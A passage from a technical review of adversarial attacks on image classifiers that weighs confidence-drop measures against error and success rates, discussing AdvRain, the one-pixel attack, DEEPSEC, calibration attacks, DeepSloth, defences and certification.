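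In a physical test, this takes more work and the choice of distance is less obvious. *AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) simulates raindrops on a camera lens, which an attacker could print on a translucent sticker. Each drop blurs part of the picture, and a random search places the drops over regions that matter to the network's decision. The number of drops serves as a budget. The accuracy of VGG-19, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs was 100% with no drops, 72% with ten, 59% with 20, 46% with 30 and 39% with 40. The smallest number of drops that changes an image's classification would be a graded measure of that image's robustness. But with real stickers, each additional number of drops tested requires another print and another set of photographs, whereas confidence drop can be measured from the photographs already taken. Confidence drop is therefore easier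 to justify in physical tests than in digital ones, where more attack runs only take computing time.

### Confidence in the one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) reports a confidence next to each success rate. This is the network's average probability for the wrong class over successful attacks only, not a confidence drop. It therefore excludes an attack that lowers true-label confidence from 0.99 to 0.55 without flipping the label.

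Like the attack on the cancer detector, theirs changes one pixel and uses an evolutionary search. On CIFAR-10 images, the search tries to raise the probability of each of the nine wrong classes in turn, and an image counts as fooled if any of the nine attempts works. They compared this with a search that changes random pixels to random colours:

| Network | Evolutionary search: success rate | Evolutionary search: confidence | Random search: success rate | Random search: confidence |
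|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 79.40% | 49.70% | 87.73% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 75.02% | 41.72% | 75.83% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 65.25% | 15.57% | 59.90% |

On the all-convolutional network, random search fooled far fewer images than evolutionary search but had higher average confidence. The same happened on Network in Network, by a small margin. One likely reason is that the two averages cover different images, since random search presumably succeeds mostly on the easiest ones. The searches also record confidence differently, as evolutionary search stops once the chosen class exceeds 50%, while random search keeps the highest confidence from 100 tries. If failures counted as zero, the averages for the all-convolutional network would be about 0.55 for evolutionary search and 0.44 for random search, which matches their ranking by success rate.

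A stronger attack doesn't necessarily produce mistakes with higher confidence. Letting the attack change three pixels instead of one raised the success rate on the all-convolutional network from 68.71% to 86.53%, but the average confidence in the wrong class stayed at about 79%.

On ImageNet, Su and colleagues used a different search, which lowered the true class's probability directly and stopped when it fell below 5%. They checked whether another class had overtaken it only after the search stopped. In effect, this was a confidence-reduction attack that they judged by the label. It fooled AlexNet, an early deep network, on 16.04% of images. The paper's abstract and results table give the average confidence in the wrong class as 22.91%, but its discussion of the results gives 5.53%. Su and colleagues describe the probabilities as nearly uniform, which seems too strong even for the lower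 figure, because a uniform distribution over 1,000 classes would give each class 0.1%. They attribute the low confidence to a search that only pushes the true class down, and they acknowledge that other objectives should give different results. Because confidence in the wrong class depends heavily on what the attacker optimized, it is a poor basis for comparing networks across papers.

### AdvRain and the choice of denominator

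A success rate can also be ambiguous. Guesmi and colleagues report that ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 41% under the AdvRain attack. They describe this as misclassification in about 59% of cases and also as a 59% drop in accuracy from clean images. The two descriptions agree only if the network got every clean image right. The table shows what an accuracy of 41% would mean at other starting points, assuming the attack never corrects a wrong label:

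| Clean accuracy | Error rate under attack | Fall in accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59% | 59 points | 59% |
| 80% | 59% | 39 points | 49% |
| 60% | 59% | 19 points | 32% |

For VGG-19 and ResNet-34, Guesmi and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 100%, which suggests that they selected images the networks classified correctly. If they did the same for ResNet-50, for which they give no clean accuracy, 59% is right under all three descriptions. They also compare AdvRain with FakeWeather, an earlier attack that imitates rain, snow and hail on the lens. They report FakeWeather's result on ImageNet as a 37% decrease in accuracy in one place and a 37% attack success rate in another, while AdvRain's corresponding figures are 61% and 65%.

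*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) treats an adversarial example as meaningful only if the network classified the clean image correctly. This favours attack success rate over error rate as a measure of the attack's effect. Carlini and colleagues note that not everyone follows this rule, and Su and colleagues followed it in one experiment but not in another. Their main CIFAR-10 experiment included images that the networks had misclassified, and they apparently treated the networks' own predictions as the true labels. Their second experiment used only correctly classified images, and the success rates for the three networks were 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%, about a third to a half of the earlier figures. Excluding misclassified images can't explain the whole drop, because the second experiment also used cleaner images and slightly different networks.

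### DEEPSEC's average confidences

Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, in 2019. It includes two confidence measures, the average confidence of the true class (ACTC) and the average confidence of the adversarial class (ACAC). Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, use both as measures of a network's quality. With $n$ misclassified adversarial images $x'_i$, true classes $y_i$ and predicted classes $\hat y_i$, they define

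$$\mathrm{ACTC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{y_i}(x'_i), \qquad \mathrm{ACAC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{\hat y_i}(x'_i)$$

Both averages leave out every image the network still classifies correctly. For attack B in the opening example, ACTC is 0.05 and ACAC is 0.95. For attack A, neither is defined, because the network misclassifies no images. ACTC therefore can't detect weak attacks that make partial progress, although its name suggests it might.

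Yang and colleagues hold that a good network should have a high average confidence in the true class (ACTC) and a low average confidence in the wrong class (ACAC). But both averages cover only successful attacks, so they can get worse when a network improves. Suppose an attack fools a network on four images, with wrong-class confidences of 0.55, 0.55, 0.95 and 0.95. The ACAC is 0.75. If a defence corrects only the two 0.55 errors, the network makes half as many mistakes, but its ACAC rises to 0.95. If the true class has all the remaining probability on each image, the ACTC also falls, from 0.25 to 0.05.

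Several of the objections in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) apply to any average over attacked images, although Carlini doesn't discuss the two confidence measures. DEEPSEC created its adversarial images on undefended networks and then tested them on defended ones, so its results measure how well attacks transfer rather than how robust the defences are. Some of the attacks were also too weak. DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.3, whereas Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same model. A faulty attack would distort the average confidence as well as the success rate.

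Carlini also criticises DEEPSEC for ranking defences by their average performance against many attacks. Security depends on the worst case, since an attacker would choose the attack that works best. DEEPSEC also averaged across different norms, which Carlini calls uninformative. Confidence drop makes the problem harder to spot, because large drops from attacks that don't change the predicted class can raise the average as much as those that do.

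In another of his examples, two attacks' success rates were calculated from different numbers of images. Against one defended network, an attack called LLC appeared to succeed 39% of the time and ILLC, its stronger iterative version, only 16.3%. DEEPSEC had tested the defence only on images that fooled the undefended network, 134 for LLC and 1,000 for ILLC, so LLC's 39% was about 52 images. If the other 866 LLC images would also have failed against the defence, LLC's success rate over all 1,000 would be about 5%, well below ILLC's.

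DEEPSEC gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Recording confidence wouldn't remove this variation, since confidences change from run to run as well as labels.

### What recent papers count as success

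Image-classification papers from 2025 and 2026 rarely, if ever, seem to count a confidence drop alone as success. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) requires a changed prediction. For a classifier that detects one disease, the score must cross 0.5. For one that detects 15 diseases, each disease has its own threshold, and an attack succeeds only if the classifier misses every disease the patient has. If the patient has three diseases, an attack fails if it hides only two, or if it lowers all three scores but leaves them just above their thresholds. The method keeps the successful image closest to the original, so its graded measure is distance rather than confidence.

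Lowering confidence comes closer to counting as success in attacks on object detectors, which find and label things in a picture, because a detector reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. An attack that lowers the confidence for a person from 0.80 to 0.60 makes the detector miss the person at a threshold of 0.70 but not at 0.50. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured attack success on six detectors at several thresholds. These ran from 0.1 to 0.7, except for the last three detectors in the table, where they ran from 0.1 to 0.4. Those three are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt describes.

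| Detector | Attack success at the lowest threshold | Attack success at the highest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% | 83.8% |
| YOLO26s | 40.7% | 67.9% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | 68.6% |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 23.1% |
| GDINO-Tiny | 4.5% | 81.2% |
| GDINO-Base | 3.6% | 77.4% |

Attack success rose with the threshold for every detector, and the paper concludes that tasks demanding more precision are more vulnerable. The detectors' ranking also changed. At a threshold of 0.1, both GDINO detectors looked more robust than YOLO-World, but at 0.4 the attack succeeded against them more than three times as often. A threshold of 0.4 may simply be more demanding for one detector than for another, because their confidence scales don't necessarily match. So even where lower confidence directly causes a failure, a success rate means little unless the threshold is given.

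### What evaluation guidance requires

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide to testing defences gives two formal definitions of robustness. One is the average smallest successful perturbation. The other is the worst-case loss within a budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\bigl(f(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $f$ is the network and $L$ the loss. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, this is the error rate under the best possible attack. If $L$ is cross-entropy, it depends only on true-label confidence, so a confidence measure is compatible with their general definition. But their practical checklist asks for accuracy, attack success rates and distances, and has no item for average confidence.

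Carlini and colleagues ask researchers in their checklist to report clean accuracy and to plot attack success against the perturbation budget until the attack reaches 100%. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should eventually succeed on every image, so they recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead. The median is safer when an attack fails on some images, because it can still be computed as long as more than half succeed. Researchers should also check that success rises with the budget, that iterative attacks beat single-step ones and that doubling the number of steps doesn't improve the attack. They warn against following the list blindly, since an ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

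They also call for choosing the strongest attack separately for each image. In the opening example, this means counting an image as misclassified if either attack changes its predicted label, which gives an error rate of 40%. Taking the lowest true-label confidence for each image gives 0.05 on four images and 0.55 on six, an average of 0.35. The combined confidence drop is 0.64, much larger than for either attack alone, although attack A caused no errors beyond those caused by B.

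Five years later, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applied the guide's checklist, as "widely accepted best practices", to a defence called Sabre. Sabre's original evaluation had found higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM, which the checklist treats as a sign of a faulty attack. The evaluation also included no attack adapted to the defence. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), researchers use ensembles of parameter-free attacks, which need no hand-tuning, when they claim that a model is robust. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that started in 2020, uses this approach. It ranks image classifiers by accuracy under a standard ensemble called AutoAttack at a fixed budget, so a confidence drop that leaves the label correct does not affect a classifier's rank.

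### How to report both measures

A paper that wants to report a confidence drop can do so without obscuring the error rate:

1. State the norm, the budget, what the attacker knows and the attack's settings. Say how many images the test used and whether it excluded any that the network already got wrong.
2. Give clean accuracy, error rate under attack and attack success rate, with the counts behind them. If there are several attacks, use the most successful one for each image.
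3. Plot success against the budget, or give the median smallest successful perturbation. In a physical test, use a practical budget such as the size of the sticker.
4. Report true-label confidence before and after the attack on all originally correct images, and separately on those that stay correct. Show the spread, and give the shares below $1/K$ and above 1/2.
5. Report top-label confidence on misclassified images separately, and don't call it a confidence drop.
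6. Give the network's calibration error on clean images and any temperature applied to the logits.
7. Repeat attacks that involve chance and report the variation between runs.

A report on a digital attack might include both measures, as in this example with invented numbers: "The network classified 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the attack flipped 390 of the 800, for an attack success rate of 49% and an error rate of 59%. On the 410 images that stayed correct, average true-label confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.74." The two rates leave out the confidence drop on the images that stayed correct, and that drop alone wouldn't show that the attack had changed almost half of the originally correct labels.

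## Can lowering confidence do harm while the label stays correct?

A fall in confidence can do harm by itself if a system uses confidence to decide what happens next. A hospital might accept a classifier's label for a scan when the confidence is above 0.9 and send all other scans to a radiologist. An attacker who lowers the confidence on correctly classified scans below 0.9 gives the radiologist more work without changing any labels. The attacker's only aim here is to reduce confidence, which is the simplest of the four goals that Papernot and colleagues listed. A confidence-only attack changes the confidence while keeping the predicted label the same.

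### Accepting some predictions and referring the rest

Selective classification means accepting predictions above a confidence threshold and rejecting the rest or referring them to a person. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted ones. For $n$ predictions, let $a_i$ be 1 if the system accepts prediction $i$ and 0 if not, and let $w_i$ be 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

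$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i a_i w_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

Suppose a system accepts 900 of 1,000 predictions, of which 18 are wrong, and refers the other 100, of which 40 are wrong. One attacker pushes the confidence of 450 correct predictions below the acceptance threshold. Another does the same and also pushes the 40 wrong referred predictions above the threshold. Accuracy over all 1,000 predictions stays at 94.2% under both attacks because no label changes.

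| | No attack | 450 correct ones lowered | 40 wrong ones raised as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 900 | 450 | 490 |
| Referred | 100 | 550 | 510 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 18 | 18 | 58 |
| Coverage | 90% | 45% | 49% |
| Selective risk | 2% | 4% | 11.8% |

Lowering confidence doubles the selective risk only because the system accepts fewer correct predictions alongside the same 18 wrong labels. The direct harm is the 450 extra referrals. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) warn in *Calibration Attacks* that such a load could slow decisions significantly. If the reviewers can handle only 200 cases, the hospital must leave 350 waiting or lower the threshold, and a lower threshold may accept some wrong labels that the original one rejected. An attacker has to raise confidence on some images to get more wrong labels accepted at the original threshold.

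A selective classifier can trade coverage against risk by moving its threshold. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every possible coverage, and the area under it (AURC) is the average of those risks. With the predictions sorted from most to least confident,

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{wrong labels among the } k \text{ most confident}}{k}$$

A classifier that gets one of five predictions wrong has an accuracy of 80%, regardless of its confidence in each. If the wrong prediction has the lowest confidence, the selective risk is zero until the system accepts all five, then rises to 1/5, so the AURC is 0.04. If the wrong prediction has the highest confidence, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 as the system accepts more predictions, and the AURC is 0.46.

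AURC depends only on the order of the confidences. An attack that lowered every confidence but kept their order would not change AURC, but it could reduce coverage at a fixed threshold to zero. For a system with a fixed threshold, coverage and selective risk at that threshold are therefore more informative.

### Networks that stop early

Confidence can also determine how much computing an image gets. A multi-exit network has extra classifiers partway through its layers and returns a label as soon as the confidence at one of them reaches a threshold. Suppose a network has four blocks that require equal computing, with an exit after each, and that 70% of images leave after the first block, 20% after the second and 10% after the fourth. Images then go through an average of 1.5 blocks. An attack that keeps confidence below the threshold at the early exits forces every image through all four blocks,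 which takes about 2.7 times as much computing even if the final label is right.

*A Panda?* (2020) introduced an attack of this kind, called DeepSloth, and tested it on four types of multi-exit network, including one based on ResNet-56, using images from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. DeepSloth reduced the networks' efficacy, the paper's measure for comparing slowdowns, by 90% to 100%. When the attacker added the same perturbation to every image, or to every image of one class, efficacy still fell by 5% to 45%.

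Ordinary attacks that aim for a wrong label did not get images past the early exits, probably because they tend to produce wrong labels with high confidence, and an image exits early whenever the network is confident, even if the label is wrong. An attacker can therefore cause a misclassification and still may not slow the network, so misclassification is not a more advanced form of confidence reduction for this purpose. *A Panda?* also found that adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, is an inadequate defence.

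### ACE and the order of confidences

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents an attack on confidence estimation (ACE) meant to make confidence useless for choosing which predictions to accept. ACE lowers confidence on images the network classifies correctly and raises it on images it gets wrong. The paper gives the example of a lender that grants loans only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. The lender checks for attacks by monitoring the model's accuracy, so it would miss ACE, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

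ACE handles each image separately:

1. It computes the gradient of the probability for the victim's predicted label and keeps only the sign for each pixel. An attacker with full access uses the victim network for this, and one without it uses surrogate networks.
2. If the predicted label is correct, it moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the probability. If the label is wrong, it moves every pixel the other way.
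3. It checks the victim's label for the new image. If the label has changed, it halves $\epsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times, and returns the original image if nothing works.

For a correctly classified image, ACE takes the same step as FGSM, the single-step method described earlier, but reduces the step size whenever the label flips. Galil and El-Yaniv judge ACE's success by comparing images, rather than on each image alone as in a label attack. They count it as partly successful once one wrong prediction has higher confidence than a correct one.

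They tested ACE on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacks without full access used ten ResNet-50 networks as surrogates. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 at a budget of 0.005, about 1.3 brightness steps. The last two columns, which are not from the paper, show the AURC each network would have first if its confidences were in random order, then if every wrong prediction ranked above every correct one. At an error rate $e$, these are $e$ and $e + e\log(1/e)$, respectively.

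| Network | Accuracy | Clean | ACE with surrogates | ACE with full access | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 436.9 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 209.8 | 521.6 | 229 | 566 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 89.7 | 236.9 | 624.8 | 282 | 638 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 207.8 | 572.3 | 265 | 617 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 185.1 | 553.3 | 223 | 558 |

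With full access, ACE brought all five networks close to the worst possible ranking of predictions by confidence. If a user had asked EfficientNet-B0 for only its most confident 20% of predictions, nearly all the labels would have been wrong.

The results with surrogates are less uniform. ResNet-50's AURC rose to more than six times its clean value, from 69.9 to 436.9, while EfficientNet-B0's rose to less than three times, from 69.1 to 185.1. ResNet-50 was also the only network whose confidences became worse than random at this budget. The surrogates had the same architecture as the ResNet-50 victim and were trained on the same set of photographs, although Galil and El-Yaniv call this setting black-box. Their attacks on an ensemble, which averaged the outputs of five ResNet-50s, suggest how much the shared architecture helps. The ensemble's AURC rose from 63.8 to 279.1 with ResNet-50 surrogates,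 but only to 182.1 with surrogates of other designs. ResNet-50's AURC of 436.9 is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve without knowing the victim's architecture.

ACE also worked on SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training which predictions to reject. A version built on ResNet-18 had 94.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a selective risk of 0.12% at 64.8% coverage. With full access and a budget of 0.005, ACE raised the selective risk at the same coverage to 7.96%, which means the network accepted nearly all of its wrong predictions. If it had accepted all of them, the risk would have been 7.98%, the 5.17% error rate divided by the coverage.

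### Lowering confidence on every image

Obadinma and colleagues studied simpler attacks that move all confidences in one direction. For an image with predicted label $k$, their underconfidence attack searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimizes

$$p_k(x+\delta) - \max_{j\neq k} p_j(x+\delta)$$

while $k$ remains the predicted label. Their overconfidence attack minimizes $1-p_k(x+\delta)$ under the same constraint. Neither needs the true label. In the main experiments, the attacker can only send images to the network and read the probabilities. The search is based on Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes, and it keeps a change only if it improves the objective without altering the label. The budget was 0.05, or nearly 13 brightness steps, and each attack ran for at most 1,000 iterations on each of 500 test images.

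The main target was a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The underconfidence attack lowered its average top-label confidence from 0.916 to 0.465 and raised its ECE from 0.052 to 0.540. Confidence ended up near 1/2 because the attack's objective is lowest when the predicted class nearly ties with the second most likely class. Pushing confidence much lower would require raising the probabilities of several other classes at once, which this objective doesn't reward.

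After the attack, accuracy exceeded average confidence by 0.416. This gap is smaller than the ECE, so confidence must still have exceeded accuracy in some bins. Those bins presumably contained mostly misclassified images, whose confidence the attack also lowered but could not bring to zero.

The same attack raised the ECE of a ResNet-50 for German traffic signs from 0.019 to 0.396. Obadinma and colleagues also combined the two directions in a maximum miscalibration attack, which lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones, as ACE does. If $q$ is the accuracy and $K$ the number of classes, the largest ECE such an attack can produce is

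$$q\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{K}\Bigr) + (1-q) = 1-\frac{q}{K}$$

because a correct prediction can have a confidence as low as $1/K$ and a wrong one as high as 1. For the CIFAR-100 network this limit is 0.991, and the attack reached 0.606.

### Is it easier to lower confidence or to raise it?

On the CIFAR-100 network, the overconfidence attack needed an average of 16.0 queries per image, and the underconfidence attack 74.3. But the overconfidence attack stops once confidence is above 0.99, and its median of one query suggests that many images needed hardly any change. For a fairer comparison, Obadinma and colleagues selected images with a confidence of about 0.9 or 0.8 and tried to move each of them by 0.1 in either direction:

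| Images | Starting confidence | Average queries to lower it by 0.1 | Average queries to raise it by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.9 | 39.4 | 225.6 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.8 | 17.5 | 30.0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 | 11.7 | 98.5 |
| Traffic signs | 0.8 | 9.2 | 18.6 |

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it in every case. Some of this difference comes from the softmax formula, because equal steps in confidence aren't equal steps in the logits. Measured by the soft margin $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, going from 0.8 down to 0.7 is a change of 0.54, and going up to 0.9 is a change of 0.81, which is 1.5 times as far. The query counts on CIFAR-100 also differ by a factor of 1.5. Starting from 0.9, reaching a confidence of exactly 1 would take an infinite change. The attack reached 0.99 on average, which is three times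 as far from 0.9 as 0.8 is. On the other two datasets the gap in queries is wider than this calculation predicts, so the formula probably isn't the whole explanation.

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, reach the opposite conclusion, that overconfidence is easier to induce than underconfidence. Their inverse adversarial attack looks for images that the network classifies correctly with as little confidence as possible. It minimizes the sum of two cross-entropy losses, one towards the true label and one, with weight $\lambda$, towards a uniform distribution over all $K$ classes. At the minimum, the true class has a probability of

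$$p_y = \frac{1+\lambda/K}{1+\lambda}$$

and each of the other classes has $\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$ less. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the confidence but also narrows the true class's lead, so that more labels flip by accident. Cheng and colleagues chose $\lambda=5$, which for ten classes gives a confidence of 0.25. Because this objective strengthens all the rivals together, it can go well below 1/2. In their ImageNet example, a ResNet-50's confidence that a dog is a Samoyed falls from 40.1% to 2.3%, and "Samoyed" remains the predicted label.

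They compared the inverse attack with ordinary PGD, the iterative label attack, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Their score amounts to the gap between average confidence and accuracy. PGD made the model overconfident by 0.85 at a budget of 0.02, and the inverse attack made it underconfident by 0.69 at a budget of 0.03.

However, PGD could change the label. Once it does, accuracy falls towards zero while confidence in the wrong label rises, so the gap can approach 1. The inverse attack has to keep the label correct, and the optimum of its objective is a confidence of 0.25 with an accuracy of 1, which gives a gap of 0.75. It therefore couldn't match PGD's 0.85 without going past that optimum. Obadinma and colleagues applied the same label constraint to attacks that raise confidence and attacks that lower it. Under that constraint, an accurate network can't become very overconfident, because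 full confidence on every image produces an ECE equal to the error rate. That rate is about 0.12 for their CIFAR-100 network, and the overconfidence attack reached 0.124. The two papers are therefore consistent. An attacker who may change labels can easily make a network overconfident, but when the labels have to stay the same, lowering confidence takes fewer queries and damages calibration more.

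The paper by Cheng and colleagues is also an unfinished draft. Two tables meant to compare their attack with an underconfidence attack are empty, and the formula for their score has the opposite sign from the one in the text. The inverse attack can change the label as well as the confidence, because it pulls the prediction towards the true label even when the network starts with a wrong one. In one example, the network classified a mosque as a water tower with 67.2% confidence before the attack and as a mosque with 4.7% confidence after it.

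### Detection

Software that checks images for tampering is worse at detecting confidence-only attacks than label attacks. Obadinma and colleagues tested three published detectors on attacks against their ResNet-50. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for CIFAR-100, where 100% means the detector separates attacked from clean images perfectly and 50% means it does no better than guessing.

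| Detector | Square Attack on the label | Its underconfidence version | PGD on the label | Its underconfidence version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 90.1% | 54.2% | 93.7% | 64.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.8% | 90.2% | 99.3% | 83.1% |
| SpectralDefense | 100% | 70.5% | 100% | 74.9% |

The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of normal images, still worked fairly well. On traffic signs, all three detectors scored between 88% and 95% against the underconfidence version of PGD, so these attacks aren't always hard to detect.

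An operator could also track average confidence, which requires no true labels. A fall from 0.916 to 0.465 would be obvious within a few dozen images, as would a jump in referrals from 100 to 550. To avoid notice, an attacker would have to target a small share of the images or lower confidence by less. The argument that confidence-only attacks escape monitoring therefore applies to operators who track only accuracy.

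### Defences

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before the attack | ECE after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training with calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
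| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling, the usual fix for miscalibration, improved the ECE on clean images but didn't help against the attack. Adversarial training helped somewhat but reduced accuracy, and training on label attacks worked better than training on the calibration attacks. Adversarial Attack on Attackers alters the logits slightly so that an attacker who relies on the reported probabilities searches in the wrong direction. It therefore defends against query-based attacks rather than against attackers who can compute gradients.

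Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for this purpose, had the lowest ECE after the attack. It moves low confidences up into a narrow range of high ones, on the assumption that an accurate network should usually be confident. Its low ECE therefore makes it look more useful for selection than it is, because a low ECE doesn't mean that a threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. Compression scaling largely preserves the order of the confidences, so it can't repair an order that an attack has reversed. Obadinma and colleagues suggest that users could still filter out the least confident images, but after a fully successful attack of this type those would be the correctly classified ones. Comparing AURC before and after the attack would have been a better test of the defence.

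Galil and El-Yaniv report that adversarial training gave no significant protection against ACE. They tested one EfficientNet-B0 trained with AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial images to improve recognition. AdvProp did give some protection at a budget of 0.0005, where ACE with full access to the model raised its AURC to 144.7, compared with 291.5 for the ordinary version. At 0.005, the two versions were about equally bad, at 569.9 and 553.3.

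Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) found a larger benefit from adversarial training in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255 and measured the ECE with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. The most damaging attack on each network raised the ECE from 0.037 to 0.472 for the network with standard training and from 0.090 to 0.135 for the adversarially trained network.

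### Certificates for confidence

Defences that look good against known attacks may fail against new ones, so some researchers try to prove limits on what any attack within a budget can do. Such a proof for a given image is called a certificate. The usual method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and combines the results. It can guarantee that no attack within a stated $\ell_2$ budget will change the predicted label. An extension also bounds the confidence from below and above.

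These certificates apply to single images. Emde and colleagues note that the certificates don't limit how much confidence and accuracy can differ over a whole set of images, and derive one that does. It uses the top-label Brier score, the mean squared difference between each prediction's confidence and its correctness, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. With the labels certified, an attacker can change only the confidences, so the score is highest when every correct prediction's confidence is at its lower bound and every wrong one's is at its upper bound.

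Suppose four predictions have confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the last one is wrong, and the certificate guarantees that an attack within the budget moves each confidence by at most 0.1. The Brier score is 0.105 before the attack. In the worst case, the three correct predictions fall to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the wrong one rises to 0.7, and the score increases to 0.165.

The ECE is harder to certify because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin, where it may add to the error or cancel part of it. Emde and colleagues search for the worst combination of confidences and bins with a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. They call the result approximate because the search may not find the true worst case.

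Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a cheaper method that works on any trained network without smoothing. For each confidence bin, they bound the gap between accuracy and average confidence under an attack of $\ell_2$ size up to $R$:

$$|\mathrm{acc} - \mathrm{conf}| \;\le\; \text{gap on clean images} + \text{sampling error} + L\,R$$

Here $L$ is the steepest rate at which confidence changes with the image, among images in the bin that are safely away from the bin's edges. For a ResNet-18 on eight sets of medical images, the bound held in 95% to 99% of bins, depending on the attack. On three other sets, whose test images differ from the images used to compute the bound, it held in only 23% to 57% of bins.

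The bound is also loose. In the eight sets where it worked well, it differed from the actual gap by an average of 0.44 to 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hospital that learned its calibration error was at most 0.6, when it was really 0.1, could do little with that information. The bound isn't strictly a guarantee either, because it uses the steepness only at the clean image, and confidence may change faster nearby. The sampling term also accounts for the limited number of test images but not for labels that an attack flips. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step.

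### Could the attacker simply flip the label?

An attacker who can lower confidence can often change the label too, and a confident wrong label usually does more harm than an unnecessary referral. Galil and El-Yaniv reply that ACE needs smaller perturbations because it only has to change the images' relative confidence, without pushing them across the decision boundary.

The paper's own results give a rough estimate of how often the full step would have changed the label. ACE at least halves its step on every image where this would happen. If the average final step is a fraction $m$ of the budget, then the share of such images is between $1-m$ and $2(1-m)$.

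| Network and access | Budget | $m$ | Labels a full step would change | AURC × 1,000, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, full access | 0.005 | 0.45 | 55% to 100% | 69.9, 555.4 |
| ResNet-50, full access | 0.0005 | 0.84 | 16% to 31% | 69.9, 269.0 |
| ResNet-50, surrogates | 0.005 | 0.67 | 33% to 66% | 69.9, 436.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0, surrogates | 0.005 | 0.89 | 11% to 22% | 69.1, 185.1 |

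The objection is right for the first row, where a single step of the permitted size would have changed most of the labels and ACE had to use a smaller step to avoid changing them. At a budget of 0.0005, the full step would have left most labels unchanged, yet ACE made the order of the confidences worse than random. But 0.0005 is only about an eighth of a brightness step, and most of the perturbation would disappear if the attacker had to save the image in an ordinary 8-bit file. The attack on EfficientNet-B0 is the best evidence for ACE, because the budget is realistic and a single step would have changed few labels, though an iterative attack would probably have changed more.

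The reply is more convincing when the attacker can't flip labels or has no reason to. If a certificate guarantees the label, the attacker may only be able to change the confidence. DeepSloth relies on low confidence at the early exits, so a confident wrong label would defeat its purpose. An attacker may also want to shut down a service. Emde and colleagues note that operators of safety-critical systems monitor calibration and may withdraw a model whose calibration suddenly deteriorates, so an attacker could force a shutdown without causing any wrong labels.

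### Does the attacker need the true labels?

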